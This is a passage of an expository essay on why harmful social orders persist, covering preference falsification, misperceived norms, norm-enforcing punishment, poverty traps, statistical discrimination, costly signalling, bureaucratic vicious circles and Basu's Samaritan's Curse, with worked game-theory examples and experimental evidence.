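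In Kuran's model, people choose whether to support the government or the opposition in public. Supporting a side improves their reputation, and it does so more when that side has more supporters. People also find it unpleasant to misrepresent themselves, and more so the further their public position is from their private one. Let *x*, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly a person privately favours the opposition, and let *S* be the share of society that they expect to support it publicly. Let *F* and *f* be the reputational benefits of supporting the opposition and the government, and let *N* be the benefit of integrity. The person speaks out for the opposition if

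*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

The left side increases with *S* and the right side decreases with it, so most people have a threshold of visible opposition at which they join in. People who dislike the government more have lower thresholds. The formula leaves out the prospect of a better government because one person's support hardly affects who rules.

A small difference in people's thresholds for speaking out can have a large effect. Suppose that ten people dislike their government. The first will speak out even if nobody else has, the second will once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who will speak once nine others have. The first person speaks, which is enough for the second, and the two of them are enough for the third, until all ten have spoken.

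If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak, so nobody follows. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of people who speak has fallen from ten to one. An observer might conclude that the second group is far more content than the first, although the two are almost identical. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) warned against inferring what a group's members want from what the group does.

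If all ten people in the second group were already speaking, none of them would have a reason to stop, since nine others would be speaking too. The group therefore has two equilibria, and a small change can move it from the quiet one to the other. If a visitor also spoke out, two people would be speaking. Both people with a threshold of 2 would then join, making four, and the rest would soon follow.

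Kuran uses this idea to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from abroad, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran thinks Iranians had hidden their discontent from everyone, including one another. In his model, growing private discontent can prepare the way for a revolution but cannot start one by itself. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he extends the explanation to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, where people had given governments they despised "an aura of invincibility" by hiding their opposition.

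Surprise is only indirect evidence for this theory, since observers can fail to foresee a revolution for many other reasons. After a regime falls, its former supporters also have a motive to claim that they always opposed it. The extreme sensitivity in the example depends partly on people sticking rigidly to their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko find that a little randomness in behaviour makes a cascade depend less on one person's threshold. In the second group of ten, any of the nine silent people could set off the cascade by speaking out once on impulse.

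### What Saudi men believed about one another

More direct evidence comes from measuring private opinions while people are still hiding them. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, did this in Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home and husbands commonly had the final say on whether their wives did. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and divided them into sessions of about 30 men from the same area. On average, each man knew half of the others in the room. The men answered anonymously on their phones whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the session would agree, with a prize for the closest guess.

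Of the men, 87% agreed, but on average they guessed that 63% did, and almost three-quarters underestimated support in their own session. In a separate national survey of about 1,500 married men, 82% agreed and 92% underestimated that share.

The men might have told the researchers that they supported women working outside the home without believing it. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some respondents in the national survey a list of policies and asked only how many they supported. For one group, the list also included letting women work outside the home. The difference between the groups' averages estimated the share of men who supported it, without any man having to reveal his own view. The estimate was 80%, so there was little sign that men had overstated their support.

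The researchers showed a randomly chosen half of the Riyadh men how many others in their session had agreed. Every man could then choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who had seen the figures, 32.0% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of those who had not. The increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support.

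Three to five months later, the researchers asked the men about their wives' work. Among those who had seen the figures, 16.2% said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8% of the others. Their wives were also more likely to have interviewed for one (5.8% compared with 1.1%). More of their wives were employed outside the home (9.4% compared with 7.4%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

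Bursztyn and colleagues also worked with a survey company that offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. When the company told women the result of the national survey, the share who chose the malls rose 15 percentage points, from 18%.

The researchers describe the situation as pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold one opinion but think that most others hold the opposite one. This slightly overstates the first experiment, because the average man already guessed that a majority of his session agreed. The misperception also wasn't the only obstacle, since two-thirds of the men who learned the truth still chose the gift card. But the experiments do show that some men had held back because of a mistaken belief about other men, and that learning a single figure was enough to change what they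 did.

Those who think limited knowledge is the deciding factor could cite this result as support, but the men's ignorance probably came partly from their own reluctance to discuss the subject. In a further survey, many men said they rarely talked about it with male friends and relatives, and these men had much larger misperceptions than those who often did.

### Wanting others to lose

People can also openly want something bad. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended a preference-based utilitarianism, thought a social total should count people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind to choose. But he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they survive such reflection.

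Suppose ten villagers enjoy humiliating a neighbour. Each gains 2 units of good from it and she loses 15. The humiliation adds 5 units to the total, so a utilitarian who counts every pleasure would have to approve of it. Ending it would not be a Pareto improvement either, since the villagers would lose their fun. If their malicious pleasure does not count, the humiliation lowers the total by 15.

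Harsanyi excludes such preferences because utilitarians count people's preferences out of goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person cannot require helping him to hurt another. On this argument, the villagers' preference is bad because of what they want, however they came to want it. They need not be confused about what they enjoy. It is not always easy to tell which preferences to exclude. A poor man who resents a rich one may be envious, or he may be objecting to an unfair arrangement, and Harsanyi would surely want to count the objection.

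Economists have tried to measure preferences for harm with a game called joy of destruction. Two anonymous players each receive some money, and each can destroy part of the other's without gaining anything. The design is supposed to remove ordinary motives such as profit, revenge and the enforcement of norms. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews the results. In the original experiment, by Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh, destruction was free. The destruction rate was 8.5% when victims were sure to learn what their partner had done. It rose to nearly 40% when the money might also disappear by chance, so that victims could not be sure whom to blame. A meta-analysis of many experiments found that people destroy about 30% of the time when they can.

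Much of this destruction comes from fear. In one version, a player could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to strike back. Nobody did so when only one of the two could strike, but when both could, somebody did 77.8% of the time. Two people without malicious preferences can therefore end up attacking if each thinks the other is likely enough to attack.

Some people do seem to destroy out of malice. In two other experiments, 15.5% and 11% of players still destroyed the money of victims who could not retaliate. But Jeon and Mago also report that the behaviour depends heavily on circumstances. Among herders in southern Namibia, 40% of those from areas with poor grazing destroyed a partner's money, compared with 23.3% of those from better areas. When experimenters described the money as the common property of a group, destruction almost disappeared. It also fell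 when players had something else to do, so some may have destroyed money out of boredom.

These experiments test whether people will take a small sum from a stranger under unusual conditions, which is weak evidence about cruelty in everyday life. But they show that some people will harm others for no gain, and that the number who do can vary greatly with the setting. This suggests that malice partly results from a society's arrangements, as well as shaping them.

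### Who may call a preference distorted?

Calling somebody else's preference distorted can be an excuse for ignoring it. Colonial officials often claimed to know what their subjects really needed. Preference falsification raises this worry least, because an anonymous survey or a secret ballot lets people speak for themselves. Harsanyi's exclusion also raises it little, since it aims to protect the victim rather than to improve the life of the person who enjoys the harm. The worry is most serious for adaptive preferences, where an outsider claims that people are wrong about their own good.

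The economist Robert Sugden has argued against correcting people's preferences, most fully in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He mainly opposes behavioural economists who want to steer people towards what they would choose if they were fully rational. Suppose a cafeteria's customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter, fruit on some days and cake on others. A manager who wants to help them might ask which they would prefer if they had full information and perfect self-control. Sugden doubts this question has an answer. Psychologists have not found a rational agent inside each customer with settled preferences that the counter's layout merely obscures. Someone who wants cake when she sees cake, and fruit when she sees fruit, is not necessarily making a mistake.

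He proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they may turn out to want, even if their wants change. On this approach, an economist should look for arrangements that people could agree to for their mutual advantage, rather than advise a government on what is good for people.

Sugden's criticism is convincing where it applies, but neither Elster nor Nussbaum needs to assume a hidden rational self. Elster asks how a want arose, and Nussbaum asks what people need to be able to do to live decently. Nussbaum also thinks governments should usually secure options and leave people free to refuse them, so someone with enough to eat may still choose to fast. She and Sugden could therefore both condemn a law that kept girls out of evening classes.

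They would disagree about the village where a class is legal but no family wants to pay for it. Under Sugden's criterion, nobody there seems to have a complaint, since a teacher could start a class as soon as families were willing to pay. That is hard to accept if the only reason the girls don't want a class is that they have never had one. But taxing every family for something none of them wants needs a justification other than their present preferences. A trial year would reduce the difficulty, because the girls could attend or stay away and say what they thought of it, but somebody would have to pay for the year before knowing whether the girls wanted the class.

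In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader raises a different worry, that outsiders often mistake a choice made under constraint for a distorted preference. Suppose a woman regularly gives most of her food to her husband and sons. She may think that she deserves less than they do, or not know how much food she needs. But she may know exactly what she is giving up, and do it because her husband might otherwise throw her out. In that case she wants food as much as anyone, and eating less is the best she can do in a bad situation. Telling her that she deserves more would not help, and could endanger her if she acted on it. She needs somewhere else to live or an income of her own.

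Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but reserves the term for preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that developed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably change under better conditions and after reflection. She denies that people with such preferences generally lack autonomy, and she wants development workers to work out with them what is wrong and what would help.

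Somebody must still decide what basic flourishing includes. Khader would settle this through discussion across cultures, and would keep the account modest enough for people with very different ideas of a good life to accept. This makes outsiders less likely to impose their own values. But a villager who depends on an aid worker for money has good reason to say what the aid worker wants to hear, so their discussion may not reveal what the villager wants.

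## The view that some orders last because of the harm they do

On the fifth view, a whole order can last because people would be harmed if they didn't comply. For example, a woman may eat too little because her husband might otherwise throw her out, even though she does not need better information or different wants.

Most of the bad orders described so far last despite their harm. If engineers widened the road until the morning jam disappeared, commuters would have even more reason to drive. The same is true of Tanya and Cinque in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If somebody compensated Tanya for whatever she loses when Cinque confesses, she would get 3 by staying silent and 5 by confessing, whatever he did, so she would still confess.

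A harm-sustained equilibrium is one that would stop being stable without the harm it does. We can identify one by taking the harm away, leaving everything else as it was, and checking whether each person's choice is still a best reply.

### Removing the harm

Suppose that a household loses 3 units of good by arming, and that an unarmed household loses 5 units times the share of its neighbours who are armed. If all its neighbours are armed, a household loses 5 by staying unarmed and only 3 by arming, so it arms. If none of them are armed, it loses nothing by staying unarmed, so it doesn't arm. "All armed" and "none armed" are therefore both equilibria. "None armed" is Pareto-better, since when all are armed, every household loses 3 units on protection it needs only because the others have weapons.

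Now suppose that weapons become less destructive, so that an unarmed household loses only 2 units times the share of armed neighbours. Even if everyone else is armed, a household loses 2 units by staying unarmed, which is less than the 3 it takes to arm. Households begin to disarm, and each one that does so makes arming less worthwhile for the rest, until nobody is armed, so the practice cannot last once it becomes milder.

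| Loss to an unarmed household if all its neighbours are armed | Is "all armed" an equilibrium? | Share of armed neighbours above which arming pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | 60% |
| 4 | Yes | 75% |
| 2 | No | Arming never pays |

Reducing the harm a little may not be enough. If the loss falls from 5 to 4, "all armed" is still an equilibrium, but it is easier to upset. Slightly more than 25% of the households would have to disarm together for the others to follow, down from slightly more than 40%.

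It also matters which harm is removed, because an order can last despite one of its harms and because of another. The 3 units that each household spends on weapons are a harm too, but if the government handed out weapons for free, "all armed" would become more secure.

Some cases are hard to classify. A farmer in Palanpur who sowed early alone would lose his seed to birds, partly because his late-sowing neighbours would have no seed in the ground to share the damage. He would be worse off than if they sowed early too, but no worse off than if he had no neighbours, and by that second comparison they only fail to protect him. Neighbours who arm themselves more clearly do harm, because an unarmed household with no neighbours would lose nothing.

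### Punishment that makes leaving costly

The simplest way for harm to sustain a practice is for people to punish those who give it up. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)", in the words of their paper's title. Their result depends on people who punish both those who break a norm and those who fail to punish.

Suppose ten villagers fast for a week every year. Each loses 4 units of good by fasting, and nobody benefits. If someone eats, each of the other nine gives up 0.2 units to take 1 unit from that person, and they do the same to anyone who doesn't punish. A villager who eats therefore saves 4 units but loses 9, and one who doesn't punish an eater saves 0.2 but loses at least 8. Each villager does best to fast and punish as long as the others do, and the calculation would be the same whether the fast was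 useful, pointless or dangerous.

One objection is that people may not punish so thoroughly. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, doubt that people punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on without end. They write that this chain "seems like a mathematical trick". If it stops at any stage, people at that stage are better off not punishing, and people at each earlier stage may then stop punishing too.

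Henrich and Boyd's alternative relies on imitation. People tend to copy whoever is doing best, but to some extent they also copy the majority. Without punishment, people would keep making a contribution that lowers their own payoff only if they copied the majority more than they copied the successful, which Henrich and Boyd think very unlikely. A much weaker tendency to copy the majority can keep punishment common. When nearly everyone contributes, punishers have to act only when somebody fails to contribute by mistake, so people who never punish do hardly any better than those who do. If people make such mistakes 1% of the time, and punishing someone lowers the punisher's payoff by a third as much as it lowers the other person's, punishment stays common in the model when copying the majority gets only about 0.3% of the weight and copying the successful gets the rest. If people in a group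 of 50 also punish non-punishers, the required weight is about half that.

Henrich and Boyd wanted to explain useful cooperation, but the benefit of cooperating cancels out of their condition for stability because contributors and non-contributors share it equally. The same reasoning would therefore protect a contribution that did the group no good. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* (2022) presents a model in which a norm spreads because following it leaves the individual worse off, whatever it does for the group, so harmful norms are as likely to evolve as beneficial ones.

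Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested whether people would enforce a harmful practice. They put 232 students in Melbourne into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 30 units of money and could pay up to 20 of them into a group account. In one version, each unit paid in gave all four players 0.2 units, so the group got back only 0.8 of every unit and did best if nobody contributed. In some groups, players could also punish one another after seeing everyone's contributions, by spending 1 unit to take 3 from somebody else.

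Players contributed an average of 0.7 units per round without punishment and 3.4 with it. The additional contributions cost each player 10.8 units over the game, not counting what they spent on punishing others or lost when punished. In another version, where the group got back exactly what it paid in, punishment raised contributions from 1.6 to 5.6. High contributors did most of the punishing, and low contributors received most of it. Revenge is an unlikely explanation, because players did not know who had punished them and their labels changed every round.

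The two kinds of group amount to a removal test. Contributions started high in both, but where players could not punish, they fell away.

In a second experiment, Abbink and colleagues asked 115 people how appropriate others would find each level of contribution. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although contributing nothing was best for the group. Participants also read records of real games, and those who saw more punishment condemned zero contributions more strongly. Punishment may have strengthened the norm of contributing as well as enforced it, though only 30 people saw records that included punishment.

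The practice was weak, since players contributed only about a sixth of what they could. It also looked like a good one, because paying into the common fund seemed generous to the other three players and not paying seemed like living at their expense, as in ordinary games where contributing helps the group. The players seem to have carried over a norm that usually works. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for "anything else" than for harmful practices that resemble cooperation. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) gives another reason for caution, because it finds that people punish uncooperative behaviour rather than departures from what most others do.

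However, what people treat as an offence depends on their group. In *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, Espín, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2022) ran a one-round game with 320 people in southern Spain, some of them Gitanos, members of Spain's Romani minority. In all-Gitano groups, players did not punish Gitanos who contributed little, but in mixed groups both Gitanos and others punished them harshly. Espín and colleagues suggest that Gitanos were protecting their ethnic identity, while the others were enforcing a general norm of cooperation.

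Rewards, as well as punishment, can keep a wasteful practice going. Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020), in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, found that inefficient contributions also increased when players could reward one another. An order that depends on rewards would survive the removal test, because nobody in it complies to avoid harm.

### Threatened and actual harm

When all ten villagers fast, nobody is punished, but the threat of a 9-unit penalty keeps them fasting. The harm that sustains an order can therefore differ from the harm people suffer under it.

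*Hell is game theory folk theorems*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, separates the two with a deliberately absurd example. A hundred prisoners each have a dial they can set from 30 to 100 each round, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the settings. Everyone wants it cooler, and the heat does no lasting damage. Yet they all choose 99 because they all follow the same rule, which is to choose 100 if anyone chose a lower setting than expected in the last round and 99 otherwise.

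A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 for one round lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees. In the next round everyone chooses 100, which raises the temperature to 100, one degree above the usual 99. If the prisoner stays at 30 in every round, the others stay at 100 and the temperature is 99.3. So the pattern is a Nash equilibrium.

The title refers to a family of results about games that people play repeatedly. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, almost any average result can occur in some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves if all the others tried to hurt them. Here a prisoner can guarantee 99.3 degrees by staying at 30, and 99 is slightly better. The same reasoning would support an equilibrium at 40 or 60 degrees, so the theorem does not predict that anyone will end up at 99.

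Readers of the dialogue objected that nobody would punish someone for making them more comfortable. The prisoners in the example do so because the rule treats failing to punish as a further offence. Another reader pointed out that two prisoners could do better by acting together. If both stay at 30 while everyone else chooses 100, the temperature is 98.6, which is better than 99 even during the punishment. Game theorists call an equilibrium strong if no group of players can gain by leaving it together, and this one is far from strong.

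The follow-up post *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* explains why the 99-degree hell is so fragile. At 99 degrees, the prisoners have almost no room to make things worse. Once one stubborn prisoner stays at 30, the others respond by choosing 100 and can't punish anyone else any further. Each of them can then turn down their own dial and be cooler at no risk.

A hell 20 degrees cooler than the original can avoid this. Suppose the prisoners normally choose 79, and raise the setting by 1 for each person who broke the rule in the last round, up to 100. If one prisoner stays at 30, the others go to 80 and the temperature becomes 79.5, so that prisoner still gains nothing by deviating. If a second joins in, the others go to 81 and the temperature rises further. The arrangement can withstand about 20 stubborn prisoners, which makes it much harder to escape than the original.

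An order becomes less stable when the threat against those who leave it shrinks, however much people suffer. In the arming example, the milder practice collapsed because the smaller loss reduced the threat against a household that disarmed. In the cooler hell, people suffer less but still have more to fear from leaving, so the two examples are consistent.

In his essay *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander imagines a country with a far more serious threat. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all the citizens must unite to kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rules. If the citizens believe that the others will do this, nobody need ever die. Without the threat of death, they would stop the shocks at once. The pain gives them a reason to stop, so the order lasts despite that harm. The threat of killing sustains it, even if nobody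 is ever killed.

### Harm that removes the means of leaving

People can also be stuck in an order when nobody threatens them. Suppose a brickworks pays its labourers just enough to feed their families. They could earn twice as much in the city, but moving costs two months' wages and they can't save anything. If the owner paid a little more, they could save enough to move, so the brickworks keeps its cheap workforce only as long as it pays badly.

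Economists call a self-reinforcing condition of this kind a poverty trap. In one simple model with a threshold, a household keeps four-fifths of its wealth each year. It adds 0.4 units by casual labour if it has less than 5 units of wealth, or 2 units by keeping livestock if it has 5 or more. A household with 2 units will then stay at 2, and one with 10 will stay at 10. If somebody gives the poorer household 2 units, it has 4, then 3.6 a year later, and gradually falls back to 2. If it gets 4 units instead, it has 6, then 6.8 a year later, and climbs towards 10, so doubling the gift makes its effect permanent.

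Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, looked for such a threshold in rural Bangladesh. They followed 6,000 extremely poor households for 11 years, using a large programme that gave cows to randomly chosen households. The households had started with different amounts, so similar gifts left some better off than others. Above a certain level of initial assets, households accumulated more and moved into better occupations, and below it the reverse happened. Balboni and colleagues also estimated that almost all the beneficiaries had been in the wrong work for them before the programme, and that the gains from correcting this would far exceed the programme's cost. This suggests that the households were poor because they lacked the assets to do better work, rather than the talent or motivation.

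Other evidence makes it doubtful that such traps are common. Aart Kraay and David McKenzie reviewed the research in 2014 and concluded that incomes rarely stagnate in the way standard models of poverty traps predict. In northern Uganda, Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez studied grants of about $400 each to young people who wanted to start a trade. After four years, recipients earned 38% more than a control group. After nine years, the control group had caught up without help, which people in a trap would not have done.

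The two findings are compatible if only some poor households face a threshold. Several economists have since reanalysed the Bangladeshi data with this in mind. *Why do people stay poor? A research agenda for poverty traps* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2026) also focuses on how to identify who is trapped.

Even a clear threshold would show only that poverty can keep a household poor. The brickworks example also assumes that this harm sustains a collective order. Supporting that assumption would require evidence that employers, lenders or neighbours rely on people being too poor to leave.

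### Harm that seems to justify itself

In other orders, the harm produces evidence in favour of the practice that causes it. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury (1993) showed how this can happen when employers use a worker's group to judge whether the worker is qualified. The employers in their model do not dislike the group, and their beliefs about it turn out to be correct.

A version with simple figures shows how. Workers decide whether to train for a skilled job that is worth 10 units more to them than an ordinary one. The cost of training varies evenly across workers from 0 to 10 units. Employers can't see who has trained, so they use a test:

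- A trained worker has a 40% chance of a clear pass and a 60% chance of an unclear result.
- An untrained worker has an 80% chance of a clear fail and a 20% chance of an unclear result.

An employer gains 1 unit by giving the skilled job to a trained worker and loses 3 by giving it to an untrained one, so hiring someone with an unclear result makes sense only if the chance that they have trained is more than 75%.

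Suppose employers believe that 80% of a group have trained. On that belief, 92% of the members with unclear results are trained, so employers hire all members with unclear results. Trained workers are now sure to get the job and untrained workers have a 20% chance, so training is worth 8 units. Everyone whose training costs less than 8 units trains, which is 80% of the group, as the employers believed.

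Suppose employers believe instead that only 40% of the group have trained. The proportion among people with unclear results is now 67%, so employers turn them down. A trained worker gets the job only 40% of the time, and an untrained one never does. Training is worth 4 units, so 40% of the group train, and the employers' belief is again correct.

Two groups with the same abilities and the same costs can therefore end up with different but accurate reputations, with members of the second group less likely to be qualified. The difference lasts because employers refuse to hire people from the second group with unclear results, which discourages the group from training. A single employer who hired them would lose money, because workers decide whether to train according to how employers in general will treat them. But if all employers hired them for long enough, 80% of the group would train, and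 employers would have no reason to go back to refusing them.

Dylan Glover, Amanda Pallais and William Pariente (2017) studied something similar in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain. New cashiers worked under different managers on different days, and their schedules were close to random, so the researchers could compare each cashier's work across managers. They measured the managers' bias with an Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair names from different ethnic groups with good or bad qualities.

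Cashiers from ethnic minorities missed more shifts, left earlier, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers when they worked under more biased managers, but majority cashiers did not. The biased managers interacted less with the minority cashiers, who apparently made less effort as a result. The managers did not seem openly hostile to them.

Minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well overall, so the averages alone would not reveal a problem. But on days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers did significantly better than majority cashiers. Glover, Pallais and Pariente think the chain may have set minority applicants a higher standard, so that their average performance would match everyone else's despite the bias.

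The study provides good evidence that a manager's bias can lower the performance of the workers the manager is biased against. The researchers did not test whether poor performance made managers more biased, so the study does not show that the two reinforce each other. Psychologists also disagree about what the Implicit Association Test measures. The mechanism differs slightly from Coate and Loury's, in which workers respond, before they are hired, to the treatment they expect from employers in general.

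### Harm as proof of commitment

People sometimes choose a burdensome practice because only a burdensome one can prove something about them. The economist Laurence Iannaccone used this idea in the 1990s to explain why some religious groups require members to wear strange clothes, restrict their diets or give up ordinary pleasures. Strict groups often do well, even though these demands appear to make membership less attractive.

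Suppose membership in a religious community is worth 10 units of good to a committed person if everyone does their share of the work. Membership is worth 4 units to half-hearted people, but if they join, they leave the work to others, and membership is then worth only 3 units to the committed. The community can't tell in advance who is committed, but it can impose a rule that is equally unpleasant for everyone.

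| Cost of the rule to each member | Do half-hearted people join? | Net value to a committed member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 3 |
| 3 | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | No | 5 |

The rule that imposes a burden of 5 units keeps the half-hearted out, and committed members are better off with it than with no rule. A rule that imposes a burden of 3 is the worst of all, because committed members bear it and it keeps nobody away. If a reformer eased the strict rule without changing anything else, the half-hearted would join and the rule would lose its purpose.

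Iannaccone thought such demands also change how members behave after joining. A man whose clothes make him unwelcome in taverns has fewer other ways to spend an evening, so he is more likely to spend it with the congregation.

This kind of harm does not necessarily make an order bad. The committed members in the example have good reason to keep their rule, given what they can find out about applicants. The objection to the rule is that members could have 10 units instead of 5 if they could observe commitment directly.

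Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) tested the theory on 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States, 30 of them religious and 53 secular. Communes suit such a test because members share the work and what it produces, so each is tempted to do less than their share. Sosis and Bressler counted the costly requirements each commune imposed, such as giving up alcohol, certain foods or contact with outsiders, and compared this count with how long the commune lasted. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but the number of requirements made no difference among secular communes.

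The theory does not easily explain the result for secular communes, because giving up alcohol should screen out half-hearted members whatever the reason for the rule. Sosis and Bressler suggest that religious belief adds something, perhaps because people who regard a rule as sacred are less inclined to ask whether it is worth following. The evidence is also only a correlation, since communes whose members were already devoted may have been able to demand more of them and would have lasted longer anyway.

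Iannaccone's believers prove their loyalty through sacrifices of their own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that people also prove their loyalty by harming others. In one of his examples, a middle manager chooses between two equally expensive ways to run a factory, one of which will probably poison the local water supply eventually. His superiors want somebody who will put the quarterly figures first. If he chooses the clean method, they may suspect that he cares about the water and might one day put it ahead of the figures. So he chooses the dirty method because the harm it does lets him show that the figures come first.

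On this account, a manager's concern for the water can make matters worse if superiors suspect it. A manager known not to care can safely choose the clean method, but one suspected of caring has a reason to choose the dirtier one to prove otherwise.

Mowshowitz's readers objected that pointless damage is an unreliable signal, because superiors may conclude that the manager is incompetent rather than loyal. They also argued that a manager might choose the clean method to send the opposite signal, since people often want allies who are known to care about others. Some readers questioned why superiors would value indifference to the water unless they expected concern for it to cost them money someday. In that case, an ordinary conflict of interest explains part of their behaviour. Another suggestion was that organisations discourage outside concerns because people with only one aim are easier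 to predict and coordinate.

Several of them also asked how often this happens, and nobody had an answer. The idea draws on *Moral Mazes*, Robert Jackall's 1988 study of American corporate managers, but a manager who damages something on purpose to show loyalty would have good reason to hide it, and an observer could easily mistake carelessness or cost-cutting for it. The argument makes it plausible that people sometimes destroy things to prove their loyalty, but it gives little reason to think that this explains many bad orders.

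### Failures that bring more rules

A practice can also last because people respond to the harm it causes with more of the same practice. The French sociologist Michel Crozier described such a vicious circle in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, which he based on studies of a clerical agency in Paris and the state tobacco monopoly in the 1950s.

The employees in both organisations wanted detailed, impersonal rules to protect them from favouritism and arbitrary treatment by superiors. For the same reason, decisions that the rules did not cover went to people too far away for anyone affected to pressure them. These people often decided badly because they knew little about local conditions. Those who knew the conditions had no authority to act and little reason to pass on what they knew.

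The rules also could not cover every situation, and whoever dealt with the exceptions gained power over the others. In the tobacco factories, almost the only unpredictable event was a machine breakdown. Only the maintenance men could repair the machines, so production workers and even supervisors depended on them, and the production workers resented this.

Poor service, bad decisions and resentment led to more rules rather than fewer. Managers issued them because they had no other way to influence their staff, and staff who felt at somebody's mercy asked for them as protection. Suppose a housing office wrongly refuses a family because a clerk misread a form. Headquarters now requires a second signature. Applications take longer, so clerks start approving urgent cases before the second signature arrives, and one of these approvals is a mistake. Headquarters then adds another form. Everyone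 wants to treat applicants fairly or to avoid blame for an error, and each new rule is a reasonable response to the latest failure.

If the rules stopped causing failures, there would be less demand for new ones. The existing rules would probably survive, though, because employees also value them as protection from their superiors. The harm therefore better explains why the rules multiply than why the organisation has them at all. Crozier thought a French dislike of face-to-face authority made the circle especially strong in the organisations he studied, so it may be weaker where people find it easier to argue with their superiors.

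## Does more concern for others improve the result?

On the structural view, the effect of caring more about others depends on the payoffs, so the same increase in concern can help in one situation and do harm in another. The view that good aims add up implies instead that when people who look after only themselves produce a bad order, caring more about one another should improve it.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with altruists

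Enough concern for others improves the result in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Tanya and Cinque each add *a* times the other's payoff to their own, where *a* is an altruism weight. The weight is 0 for a selfish person and 1 for someone who cares about the other as much as about herself.

- If Cinque cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* to Tanya and defecting is worth 5. Cooperating is at least as good if *a* is 2/3 or more.
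- If Cinque defects, cooperating is worth 5*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*. Cooperating is at least as good if *a* is 1/4 or more.

If Tanya and Cinque each give the other's payoff at least 2/3 of the weight they give their own, each therefore does best to cooperate whatever the other does. Both then get 3 instead of 1, and neither has to care about the other as much as about themselves.

A smaller amount of concern may achieve little. If both give the other's payoff a weight below 1/4, both still defect. Between 1/4 and 2/3, each does best by doing the opposite of the other. At 1/2, for example, if Cinque cooperates, Tanya values cooperating at 4.5 and defecting at 5, so she defects. If he defects, she values cooperating at 2.5 and defecting at 1.5, so she cooperates. Unless they choose at random, one of them ends up with a payoff of 5 and the other with 0. The total is higher than under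 mutual defection, but the one who cooperates is worse off than if both had been selfish. The same happens if Tanya's weight is above 2/3 and Cinque is selfish.

### The Samaritan's Curse

Tanya's concern has a good effect because her cooperation benefits Cinque whatever he does. In *The Samaritan's Curse*, Basu (2020) constructs a game without this feature. Two rich players each choose A, B or C, and their choices also affect a poor bystander, who makes no choice. Each cell lists the dollar earnings of player 1, player 2 and the bystander, in that order.

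| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 102, 102, 20 | 80, 120, 4 | 108, 108, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 120, 80, 4 | 104, 104, 6 | 80, 102, 10 |
| Player 1: C | 108, 108, 0 | 102, 80, 10 | 106, 106, 4 |

A selfish player's best reply is B if the other chooses A or B, and A if the other chooses C. The only equilibrium is therefore (B, B), where each player gets 104 and the bystander gets 6.

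A good Samaritan persuades the players to care about the poor. Each player now adds the poor bystander's earnings to their own, but still ignores those of the other player, who is rich. The next table shows what each outcome is now worth to the two players.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 122, 122 | 84, 124 | 108, 108 |
| Player 1: B | 124, 84 | 110, 110 | 90, 112 |
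| Player 1: C | 108, 108 | 112, 90 | 110, 110 |

A player's best reply is now B if the other player chooses A, and C if the other player chooses B or C. The only equilibrium is (C, C), which leaves the bystander with 4, less than before the Samaritan arrived. If both players chose A, the bystander would get 20, and each player would earn only 2 less than they did when they were selfish.

The decline begins when a player at (B, B) generously moves to C, giving up 2 dollars to raise the bystander's earnings from 6 to 10. This reduces the other player's earnings from 104 to 80. The other player can then get 106 by also moving to C, and this gain of 26 outweighs the 6 dollars that the bystander loses. The players also cannot stay at (A, A), because either one could gain 18 dollars by switching to B, while the bystander would lose only 16.

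Basu argues that even if truly moral players noticed the harm and went back to acting selfishly, this would not last. If both returned to B, each would again see that moving to C alone would help the bystander, and each would expect the other to see it too.

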